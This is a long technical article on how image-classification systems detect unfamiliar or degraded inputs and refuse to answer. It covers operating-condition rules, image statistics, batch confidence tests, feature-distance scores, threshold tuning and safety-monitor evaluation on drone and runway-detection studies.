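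### When refusals fall unevenly

A system that uses a single threshold can refuse some groups far more often than others. At the unfamiliar sites, Padmanaban and Feng's system refused 25 per cent of minivans but only 2.4 per cent of SUVs. A system that refuses dark images would serve people less well in a northern winter or on a night shift.

If the system never refused, the same groups would get more wrong answers instead, so their treatment would still be unequal. Refusals are at least visible, so developers can count them by group and place and collect more training images where they are common. Developers can also set an error limit for each class. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) gives a method for two classes that keeps each class's error rate below its limit while refusing as little as possible.

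Separate guarantees for each group need a lot of labelled data, however. Priye and colleagues consider a system whose true error rate is 5 per cent and must be shown to be below 10 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of showing this requires 179 accepted calibration examples for one group, but 450 for each of fifty groups, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9 per cent, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. In one of their tests, with requests to a conversational assistant, about six of the eighteen kinds of request got no guaranteed answers.

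Refusing some people more often than others is acceptable only if those people get a fallback about as good as the answer that others receive. If the fallback is a long wait or no service, the harm of refusing, c, is greater for them, and a system that uses one average value of c for everybody will refuse them too often.

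## How can a system detect that an image is outside its limits?

A system can check the conditions around the camera, simple properties of the image, the network's recent confidence levels, or the network's internal values as it processes the image. It compares what it measures with a record of normal operation, and each check misses some problems that another can catch. Every check also needs a threshold, which developers often have to choose without examples of the conditions that worry them.

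### Rules on operating conditions

The simplest check is to compare clock and sensor readings with limits that engineers set beforehand. The system refuses to answer whenever a reading falls outside them. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of allowing operation only between 10 am and 2 pm.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such rules on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searched the images from a downward-facing camera for people, because the taxi must not land on anyone. The network's operational design domain (ODD) had four rules:

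| Reading | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 metres |
| Speed | 0 to 10 metres a second |
| Camera angle | Within 10 degrees of straight down |
| Position | Inside mapped areas of one airfield |

The height rule matters because people cover fewer pixels when the drone is higher. Satellite positioning does not measure height above the ground directly, so the program looks up the height of the terrain on a map and subtracts it.

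The team made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins. On some, it deliberately broke the rules by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In a random sample of 587 images, the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the rules, those figures were 87 and 96 per cent. The rules excluded many difficult images, but the size of the improvement depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside them.

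For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, so the flight was within the limits on height, speed and angle. Rules like these cannot detect a fault in the image itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* makes the same point about landing aircraft. Its test adds noise, fog or brightness to runway pictures without changing the recorded position of the aircraft, so a rule about position accepts every damaged picture.

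### Simple statistics of the image

To check the image itself, Torens and colleagues calculate four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Property | Calculation | What a low value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Average grey value, divided by 255 | Too little light |
| Saturation | Average strength of colour, divided by 255 | Haze |
| Entropy | Variety of grey values, divided by its maximum | Low contrast |
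| Edge amount | Share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours | Blur |

Entropy comes from the share p(i) of pixels that have each grey value i:

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

If half the pixels have the value 50 and half have the value 200, the entropy H is 1 bit. The maximum for 256 grey values is 8 bits, so the normalised entropy is 1/8, or 0.125. A completely black image has an entropy of 0.

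Before the system goes into use, developers calculate the four properties for every training image. They fit each property with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. They then choose a cut-off beyond which the training set contains too few images to justify trusting the network.

Suppose the brightness of the training images fits a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the developers refuse the most extreme 1 per cent of this distribution, half at each end, the monitor accepts brightness values from 0.146 to 0.854. These limits are average grey values of about 37 and 218 on a scale of 0 to 255.

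A picture with an average grey value of 100 has a brightness of 0.39, so the monitor accepts it. The monitor still accepts the picture at half that brightness (0.20) but refuses it at three tenths (0.12). These limits are based only on how common each brightness was in training, so the network might still be accurate at 0.12 or already unreliable at 0.20. Developers can find out only by testing it on labelled images.

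The monitor also refuses some familiar images, about 360 an hour at ten images a second with a 1 per cent cut-off. If all four properties have such a cut-off and vary independently, 3.9 per cent of familiar images (1 − 0.99⁴) have at least one extreme value. In the design by Torens and colleagues, a warning light alerts the pilot to refusals and a counter shows how many images the monitor has refused in the last 30 seconds.

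In the flight with tape on the lens, brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on other flights. Only the edge amount showed the blur, at no more than 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. This is probably because the other three properties don't depend on where pixels are in the image, while the edge amount is calculated by comparing neighbouring pixels.

Even the edge amount doesn't measure most of what a picture shows. Turning a photograph upside down changes none of the four values, although it changed VGG19's answer from "ski" to "shovel". A well-lit frog can also have the same values as a well-lit cat. A night picture can have normal brightness because the camera amplified the signal, although the resulting grain might give it an unusual edge amount.

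These four properties came from interviews with experts on machine perception, and another task may need different ones. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) describes a process for choosing properties. A system can also compare the content of images. Keser et al. (2025) use a separate, general-purpose vision network to compare what a car's camera records with the training images.

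### Testing a stream of answers

Networks are sometimes unsure about ordinary images, so a single low confidence value is weak evidence of a problem. A change can be much clearer across a thousand recent values. Sun and Lampert's KS(conf) compares the network's confidence values on a batch of recent images with those recorded when an expert had confirmed that conditions were normal.

For each new image, the program calculates the share of the recorded confidence values that are lower than the new one. Call this share u. If conditions have not changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The program sorts the m values in a batch from u₁ to u_m and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the batch and an even spread:

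KS = max over k of max(k/m − u_k, u_k − (k − 1)/m)

Suppose five images give the values 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45. All five are at or below 0.45, but an even spread would put only 45 per cent of them there, so the largest gap between the two proportions is 0.55.

The alarm threshold depends on the batch size and on how often the operator will tolerate a false alarm. Sun and Lampert list these thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent of batches:

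| Images in the batch | Alarm if KS is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.489 |
| 100 | 0.161 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 |

A gap of 0.55 does not trigger the alarm with five images, but it would with ten. For large batches, the threshold is approximately √[−0.5 × ln(α/2) / m], where α is the false-alarm rate and m is the number of images in the batch. With a hundred times as many images, the system can therefore detect a gap about a tenth as large.

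The table also shows why the method cannot usefully judge a single image. With m = 1, the statistic is the larger of u and 1 − u, so it exceeds 0.995 only if the confidence is among the lowest or highest half per cent of the recorded values. The test would miss a wrong answer with an ordinary confidence value, and some correct answers would trigger the alarm. Sun and Lampert point out that a test on single images can catch more problems only by raising more false alarms, whereas a test on batches can also catch more by using larger batches.

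KS(conf) was tested on five networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images were video frames and photographs of ten kinds of animal outside the networks' classes. With batches of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate rounded to 100 per cent for every network and every source of images.

Simpler tests did worse. One that raised an alarm when the average confidence in a batch was too low detected none of the batches of bobcats, because the networks were more confident about bobcats than about familiar images. A version that also reacted to high averages detected the bobcats but only 65 per cent of the batches of sheep. KS(conf) compares the whole distribution of confidence scores, so it can detect a change that leaves the average almost the same.

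Sun and Lampert also darkened familiar pictures. Halving every pixel value changed the confidence values of four of the networks. The fifth, NASNetAlarge, barely reacted, so the test could not detect halved pixel values and only rarely detected values cut to a third. The experiment did not check answers against the correct labels, so it does not show whether NASNetAlarge was still answering correctly.

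At ten images a second, a batch of 1,000 images takes 100 seconds to arrive, and a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. At 36 batches an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about one false alarm every three hours. Lowering the rate to 0.01 per cent reduces this to about one every twelve days and raises the threshold only from 0.051 to 0.070.

These rates depend on the images being independent, and Sun and Lampert drew their test batches at random. Consecutive frames from a car are nearly identical, so a long wait behind one lorry could produce an unusual batch on an ordinary day. The developers would have to use images taken further apart in time or measure the false-alarm rate on real journeys.

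An alarm from KS(conf) means that the mix of images has changed, which is not always harmful. It could go off if a shop's customers suddenly bought only cheap products that the network recognised easily. Sun and Lampert therefore designed the test to alert a person without blocking any answers.

To help that person, the program picks out suspicious images. If it needs ten from a batch of 1,000, it divides the range of u into 100 equal bins, which would normally hold about ten images each, and takes ten from the fullest bin. This consistently found more unfamiliar images than choosing at random. Picking the ten images with the least confident answers worked very well for bats but was worse than random for blue whales and bobcats.

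### Scores from the network itself

To refuse a particular image, the system needs a score for that image. Many scores use either the logits or the features in the layer before them. Write z₁ to z_K for the logits, p₁ to p_K for the softmax probabilities and h for the list of features:

| Score | Formula | Stored beforehand | Refuse if the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max over j of pⱼ | Nothing | Low |
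| Energy | −ln Σ exp(zⱼ) | Nothing | High |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)] | Average features μ_c of each class; their covariance Σ | High |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from h to the k-th nearest training image's features | Features of the training images | High |

Maximum softmax probability is the network's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

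#### Energy

Energy uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In the earlier example of the cat, chicken and dog, the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 give an energy of −2.57. Subtracting 100 from all three leaves the confidence at 0.69 but raises the energy to 97.43, so a system using energy would refuse the image.

Energy also works better than confidence in the earlier dimming example. At full brightness, the network was right with a confidence of 0.71 and logits of 4, 1 and 3. At quarter brightness, it was wrong with a confidence of 0.83 and logits of 1, 0.25 and 3. The energy rises from −4.35 to −3.18, so a system that refuses to answer when the energy is above −4 would accept the right answer and reject the wrong one.

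At three times the original brightness, however, the logits are 12, 3 and 3 and the energy is −12.0. By this score, the overbright picture looks more familiar than the original. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, also found that energy separated right answers from wrong ones less well than plain confidence did on altered ImageNet pictures, for all five of their main networks.

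#### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from an average, allowing for how much the numbers usually vary and whether they vary together. Torens and colleagues also suggest it for their image properties, where it is easier to picture. Suppose that bright training images also tend to be colourful, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two properties. If an image's brightness is a standard deviations above average and its saturation is b standard deviations above average, then:

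distance² = (a² − 2 × 0.8 × a × b + b²) / (1 − 0.8²)

An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both brightness and saturation has a distance of 1.6. One that is 1.5 above in brightness and 1.5 below in saturation has a distance of 4.7. Neither value is extreme alone, but the combination is unusual, so separate limits on each would miss it.

With a network's features, the same calculation uses hundreds of numbers. The score is the distance to the nearest class average. This score works best when the features of every class form clouds of roughly the same shape, because the formula uses one covariance for all classes.

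The nearest-neighbour method stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image's features to, for example, the hundredth closest stored set. It does not assume that the training features follow any particular distribution. Using the hundredth neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training image from making everything near it look familiar. The method needs memory to store the features and time to search them.

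Another method, which takes less computation, is to record the smallest and largest value of each feature within each group of training images. These ranges form a box for each group, and the system refuses an image whose features fall outside every box. The runway monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* builds its boxes only from correct detections, so that the network's known errors don't count as normal.

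Valentin and colleagues look for particular features instead of measuring a distance. They break the internal numbers of a landing network into 512 recurring patterns. Some respond to the runway's structure, others to haze or the picture's colouring. A small classifier uses 34 of these patterns to decide whether the network has found enough of the runway.

This monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

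All these methods depend on the features the network extracts from the image. If a dark picture of a dog produces the features of a typical cat, its distance from the cats in the training set is small and the system accepts the wrong answer. The system can also reject a picture that the network classifies correctly, because its features are unfamiliar.

### Combining confidence with feature distance

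Confidence reduces all the features to one number, so many changes to the features barely affect it. Shin and Kim designed CANARY to recover some of the lost information without retraining the network. The method has four steps, and they tested it on networks such as ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features.

1. *Find the residual.* Developers take the training images that the network classifies correctly and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. For a new image, CANARY removes the part of the features that lies along those directions. If μ is the average of the features and the columns of V are the 512 directions, the remainder, or residual, is:

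   r = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The directions that CANARY removes mostly separate one class from another, and confidence already reflects that separation.

2. *Measure the distance to the predicted class.* If the network answers "cat", CANARY compares the residual only with those of correctly classified training cats. It measures the distance to the hundredth nearest.

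3. *Turn both scores into percentiles.* The residual score s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. The confidence score s_m is the share with no higher confidence. Validation images are ones that developers keep out of training and use for adjusting the system.

4. *Combine them.* The final score is a weighted sum of logarithms, and low values mean that the answer is less reliable:

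   S = w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r

Developers choose the weight w on ordinary validation images, so they need no examples of the future shift.

Suppose one answer has s_m = 0.60 and s_r = 0.02. Its confidence is fairly normal, but its residual is very unusual for the predicted class. A second answer has s_m = 0.40 and s_r = 0.50. With w = 0.8, the scores are −1.19 and −0.87, so CANARY would refuse the first answer before the second, although the network was more confident in the first. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −0.91, so CANARY would refuse the second answer before the first.

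Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each. Seventy-five of the conditions were ImageNet-C's fifteen kinds of damage at five strengths. The other two were a collection of difficult natural photographs and a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Shin and Kim measured how far each method's risk–coverage curve lay from that of an ideal system, which refuses all its wrong answers before any right ones. By this measure, CANARY matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition. By AUROC, it matched or beat confidence alone in 379 combinations and was never worse by more than 0.0002.

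Those counts include some very small improvements. The average AUROC over the 77 conditions shows the size of the gains for three of the networks:

| Network | Weight on confidence, w | Confidence alone | CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

In 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, CANARY orders about 8 more pairs correctly than confidence does for ViT-B/16, and about 88 more for EfficientNet-B4. CANARY helped most where confidence poorly predicted correctness on ordinary images, so developers can estimate the benefit before they encounter a shift. The same pattern held for two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training: the one with less reliable confidence gained 0.0042, and the other gained 0.0008.

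CANARY produced larger gains in some cases, such as raising the AUROC of Swin-B, another vision transformer, from 0.8197 to 0.8388 on the drawings and other renditions. Even a small gain may be worth having because the method needs little extra computation and storage. The extra calculation took about 50 microseconds an image on a desktop graphics card, and the stored features for ViT-B/16 filled about 0.6 gigabytes.

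CANARY cannot detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. The tests also leave out two cases that matter for a camera at night: classes that the networks did not know, and darkening, which ImageNet-C does not include.

### Choosing a threshold for an unknown shift

Someone must set a threshold before any of these scores can be used to accept or reject an answer. A common convention is to set it so that the system accepts 95 per cent of its correct answers on familiar images, regardless of how many wrong ones it also accepts. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared this convention with thresholds they tuned on labelled images.

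They tested confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and boxes on six networks. Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time, including new classes, deliberate attacks and pictures brightened by a factor of 3. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat that the monitor would face
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
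- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

Tuning means trying every possible threshold and keeping the one that scores best on a chosen measure. Dang and colleagues first used F1, which combines the share of errors that the monitor rejects (recall) with the share of its rejections that are really errors (precision). In 116 of 864 experiments, tuning with F1 produced a monitor that rejected every image in the final test. If 60 per cent of the tuning images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and a fairly high F1 of 0.75.

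They then tried balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers before calculating F1. As an alternative, they used the geometric mean, or g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of wrong answers rejected × share of right answers accepted)

Rejecting everything makes the second share 0, so the g-mean is also 0.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set included the threat that the monitor would later face, which is impossible for a shift nobody has foreseen. Adding a collection of other threats to the tuning set did not help. When the threat was unknown, the best choice was to tune on familiar images alone, using the g-mean. This also gave a better balance than the 95 per cent convention, which rejected fewer correct answers but missed more wrong ones.

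Dang and colleagues examined one case to see why the extra threats did harm. The monitor scored some of the added images as very unusual although the network classified them correctly, and scored others as normal although they caused errors. The scores for right and wrong answers therefore spread out and overlapped, and the resulting threshold suited neither the familiar images nor the new threat. Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower set of related threats might work better, but did not test this.

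The g-mean gives equal weight to the two shares, which may not match what errors and refusals cost. Suppose a strict threshold rejects 80 per cent of wrong answers and 15 per cent of right ones, while a loose threshold rejects 50 and 5 per cent. Their g-means are 0.82 and 0.69, so tuning would choose the strict one. Now let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal 0.3. The total cost for 1,000 images depends on how many answers are wrong:

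| Policy | 60 wrong answers in 1,000 | 448 wrong answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 448 |
| Loose threshold | 53 | 299 |
| Strict threshold | 69 | 222 |

The first column resembles ordinary conditions, and the second uses ResNet-34's error rate at brightness factor 3. The strict threshold is worse than having no monitor in ordinary conditions, but it is clearly the best of the three options on the overbright images. The right threshold therefore depends on how common errors will be, which developers do not know for an unforeseen shift.

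A system could combine both kinds of check by normally using the loose threshold and switching to the strict one when a light sensor or a test such as KS(conf) shows that conditions have changed. Developers would still have to test this combination, because a real shift can also change the share of errors each threshold catches.

Developers must also choose a score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best score depends on the network and the shift. Simple scores based on the network's class probabilities were best at finding ordinary misclassifications, while some scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as images grew less familiar.

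They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network from eight measurements, such as how tightly the features of each training class cluster together. The prediction needs no unfamiliar images for the new network. They fitted it on one design, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. Compared with always using the strongest single score, using the best score on the predicted shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55 to 80 per cent. That figure assumes that the developer picks the best score on the shortlist, which the method does not identify. The method also does not set the threshold.

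## How many errors do detectors catch, and how many correct answers do they reject?

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, three monitors together caught 48 per cent of a runway-finding network's errors but also rejected 39 per cent of its correct answers. Other tests give very different figures, depending on the network, the images and the thresholds. Errors get through partly because many detectors look for unfamiliar images, and even one that found them all would miss the network's errors on familiar images.

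### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues measured how well a system would do with a detector that perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Nobody has built such a detector, but they knew which collection each test image came from, so they could simulate one by accepting every image from the familiar collection and rejecting every image from the unfamiliar one.

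Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar image sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers) with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes. Another three contained the familiar test pictures, with one set brightened by a factor of 3, one blurred and one pixelated. The last three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, small changes designed to make a network fail. The team tested all 27 pairings on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet.

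With new classes, every rejection by the perfect detector was justified, but the median share of errors it caught across experiments was below 93 per cent. On altered pictures and attacks, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

ResNet-34's results on brightened pictures help to explain this. Suppose a test contains 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The network gets 6.3 per cent of the ordinary pictures wrong, and the perfect detector accepts all 630 of those errors because the pictures are familiar:

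| Unfamiliar pictures | Errors on them | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 4 times brighter | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
| 3 times brighter | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| 2 times brighter | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |

The perfect detector does worst on the mildest shift, factor 2, where it rejects 8,040 correct answers to remove 1,960 wrong ones. It also misses the 630 errors on ordinary pictures, which make up a quarter of all errors.

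These shares also depend on how common unfamiliar images are. If new classes made up a tenth of the images instead of half, the perfect detector would catch only 64 per cent of the errors, because a larger share of the errors would be on familiar images.

### Detecting errors is a different task

The perfect detector's results support Guérin and colleagues' view that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong answers it rejects. Developers can easily measure this with labelled test sets.

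The best monitor for catching a network's errors may not be the best for catching unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across all 54 combinations of image sets and networks. The box method, which rejects images whose features fall outside the ranges seen in training, clearly caught the most errors, but it did not have the same lead at catching unfamiliar images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on two separate tasks, finding ordinary errors and detecting unfamiliar images. For the second task, they excluded familiar images that the network had misclassified, so catching ordinary errors could not improve a score's results. On vision transformers, simple probability scores were best at finding ordinary errors, while the best scores for unfamiliar images often measured how much of an image's features could not be rebuilt from patterns in the training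 features. A developer who chose a score using only one of these tests could easily pick one that does poorly on the other task.

Developers should also build a monitor differently if they want it to catch errors. ResNet-34 misclassifies only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, but many of these have unusual features that stretch the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left such pictures out, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent. With or without them, about 68 per cent of the rejected answers were wrong. The gain is small, but leaving the pictures out takes almost no extra work.

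Any monitor will catch errors if it rejects enough images, so a fair test compares it with rejecting images at random. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one no better than chance. In one test, LeNet, a small network trained on German road signs, also received Belgian ones. At telling the two apart, a monitor that tried to reconstruct each picture scored 0.01, one based on adjusted confidence scored 0.03 and a box monitor scored 0.23. The box monitor flagged about 90 per cent of the Belgian signs, but also 61 per cent of the German ones. LeNet is very simple, so current networks may give their monitors better features.

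### Measuring gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that cover both the errors a monitor catches and the correct answers it rejects. In the simplest case, the system judges each image separately and every error counts equally:

safety gain = wrong answers rejected / all images

residual hazard = wrong answers accepted / all images

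availability cost = right answers rejected / all images

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. A monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard, but its availability cost equals the network's accuracy.

The general version scores each outcome on how safe it is and how far it helps the system do its job. Safety gain is the average improvement in the safety score when the monitor is added. Residual hazard is the remaining gap in safety score between the monitored system and one with a perfect network. Because each outcome has its own score, a missed pedestrian on the road can count for more than one on the pavement, and a refusal can count as dangerous if the fallback is dangerous.

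### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, from April 2026, applied the simple version to YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network that draws a box around the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. The operational design domain (ODD) required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and a sideways angle of up to 4 degrees. It also limits how far the aircraft may tilt or turn.

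The study started with a training set of 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio and kept only the 7,868 inside the cone. It trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used the other 1,458, which showed five different runways, for validation. Splitting the images by runway matters because pictures of the same runway look so alike that a network could do well on them without learning to recognise new runways. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some from outside the cone.

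Three monitors worked in series, each seeing only the images that the previous one had accepted:

| Monitor | What it checks | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Position monitor | Whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone | Before the network |
| Image monitor | Brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount | Before the network |
| Feature monitor | Whether the network's internal values fall inside boxes built from correct detections | After the network |

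The study counted a predicted box as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. The usual threshold is 50 per cent. An image with a missed runway or an extra box also counted as an error. By these criteria, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

The last column gives the selective risk, which is residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted:

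| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Position and feature | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Image and feature | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
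| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Out of every 1,000 images, the three monitors together reject 97 wrong answers and 311 right ones. They accept 105 wrong answers and 487 right ones. This cuts the residual hazard by about half, but mostly because the system answers far fewer images. Rejecting 408 images at random would leave about 120 wrong answers, only 15 more than the monitors leave. The error rate among the answers the system gives falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent.

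About 38 per cent of the answers the feature monitor rejected were wrong, compared with 22 per cent for each of the other two monitors. When added to the other two, the image monitor rejected another 131 images in 1,000, and the answers for 23 of those were wrong. That is 17.6 per cent, the same as the error rate without it, so on ordinary images it did no better than rejecting answers at random.

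The selective risk supports combining the position and feature monitors, but not adding the image monitor for ordinary conditions. The study notes that the gains from combining monitors nearly equal the sum of their separate gains, and takes this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. This is weaker evidence than the selective risk, because monitors that rejected images independently and at random would show nearly the same pattern.

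The image monitor also rejected 19 per cent of familiar images, far more than its design would suggest. The study gives 1 per cent as an example cut-off for each property. At that setting, a monitor checking four independent properties should reject about 4 per cent. The test runways were new, so their surroundings may have given the pictures unusual colours or contrast.

### Brightened runway images

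The study then tested the image and feature monitors, each working alone, on altered pictures. Its "brightness" change came from ImageNet-C, so it made the pictures brighter, not darker:

| Severity | Error rate with no monitor | Image monitor: residual hazard | Image monitor: availability cost | Feature monitor: residual hazard | Feature monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.281 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.215 | 0.085 |
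| Middle | 0.451 | 0.005 | 0.537 | 0.323 | 0.090 |
| Highest | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |

At the lowest severity, the image monitor catches 85 per cent of the errors, but it rejects 81 per cent of all images, including 57.2 per cent that the network answered correctly. Random rejection at the same rate would leave a residual hazard of 0.053, not much worse than the monitor's 0.043. At the highest severity, the system makes no errors because the monitor rejects every image.

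The image monitor therefore in effect switches the system off in unusually bright conditions. At the highest severity, this is sensible if a refusal does less than about 60 per cent as much harm as an error. At the lowest severity, only 29 per cent of the rejected answers were wrong, so the harm from a refusal would have to be less than 29 per cent of the harm from an error.

The feature monitor's rejections are more accurate than the image monitor's, but it rejects too few images. At the lowest severity, it rejects 15 per cent of images, and the network is wrong on 44 per cent of those. At the highest severity, it still accepts 70 per cent of images, and the network is wrong on 57 per cent of those. The study reports only one setting for each monitor, so a looser image monitor or a stricter feature monitor might better balance errors caught against correct answers rejected.

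In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3 per cent of images, but the image monitor rejected 94.7 per cent of all images, including most of those the network got right. Under a middle level of "frosted blur", the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

Under the heaviest noise, the feature monitor did worse than chance. The network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, yet only 36 per cent of the answers the monitor rejected were wrong. One likely reason is that this monitor examines the features of each box the network draws. If noise stops the network from finding any runway, the monitor has no box to examine and misses the error.

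The study argues that a high rejection rate is acceptable under such damage because the damage should be rare in practice. That may be reasonable for an aircraft with another way to find the runway, but low sun and fog are common conditions for a car. The study also concludes that the monitors' availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

### When a missed object is dangerous

Counting all errors equally can favour a monitor that catches many harmless mistakes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* therefore tested its monitors on driving photographs in two ways, first counting every missed object as an error, then counting only missed cars that had stopped in the road ahead.

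In the test on all missed objects, a monitor that decided at random had a safety gain of 0.20 and an availability cost of 0.24. Two trained monitors, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, were hardly better than guessing, with safety gains of 0.19 and 0.18 and an availability cost of 0.21 each. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, since the object detector was the same, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between monitors mean little.

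When only stopped cars counted, a neural-network monitor had the highest safety gain (0.0048) and an availability cost of 0.77. In 1,000 images, it would catch about five dangerous errors and needlessly reject 769 images. The paper's own monitor, which groups images by driving conditions, had an availability cost of only 0.03 but caught no dangerous errors.

A detector can miss a car in one image without causing a crash. In the paper's scenario, a tracking program keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses would lead to a collision. Fourteen misses in a row are therefore much more dangerous than fourteen scattered across a journey, but measures that treat each image separately score both the same.

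### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores and thresholds cannot fix the usual approach. They mainly criticize methods that use the features or logits of a network trained only on familiar classes. A feature distance measures how unusual the network's representation of an image is, and low confidence indicates uncertainty about which of its classes to choose. Neither establishes whether the image came from a different source than the training images.

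A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, cats and trucks) shows how the feature distance can fail. It classified about 95 per cent of new pictures of these classes correctly. It was then given pictures of dogs. Telling cats from planes and trucks does not require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

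Many ImageNet pictures show several objects but have only one official label, so a network may reasonably split its confidence between two correct names. Li and colleagues found that confidence and similar scores separated these familiar pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Larger networks reduce the problem but do not remove it. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, so it had information a real detector would lack. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 network, it wrongly ranked more than 5 per cent of the pairs in a difficult test. They treat this as the lowest error any method using those features could achieve. A more complex classifier might do somewhat better, but it would also need examples of the unfamiliar images.

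#### Rare images and unfamiliar ones

Models of the training images themselves, without a classifier, have a related problem. They estimate p(x), which measures how common an image x is among familiar images. What matters for detection is how much more common the image is among unfamiliar ones:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

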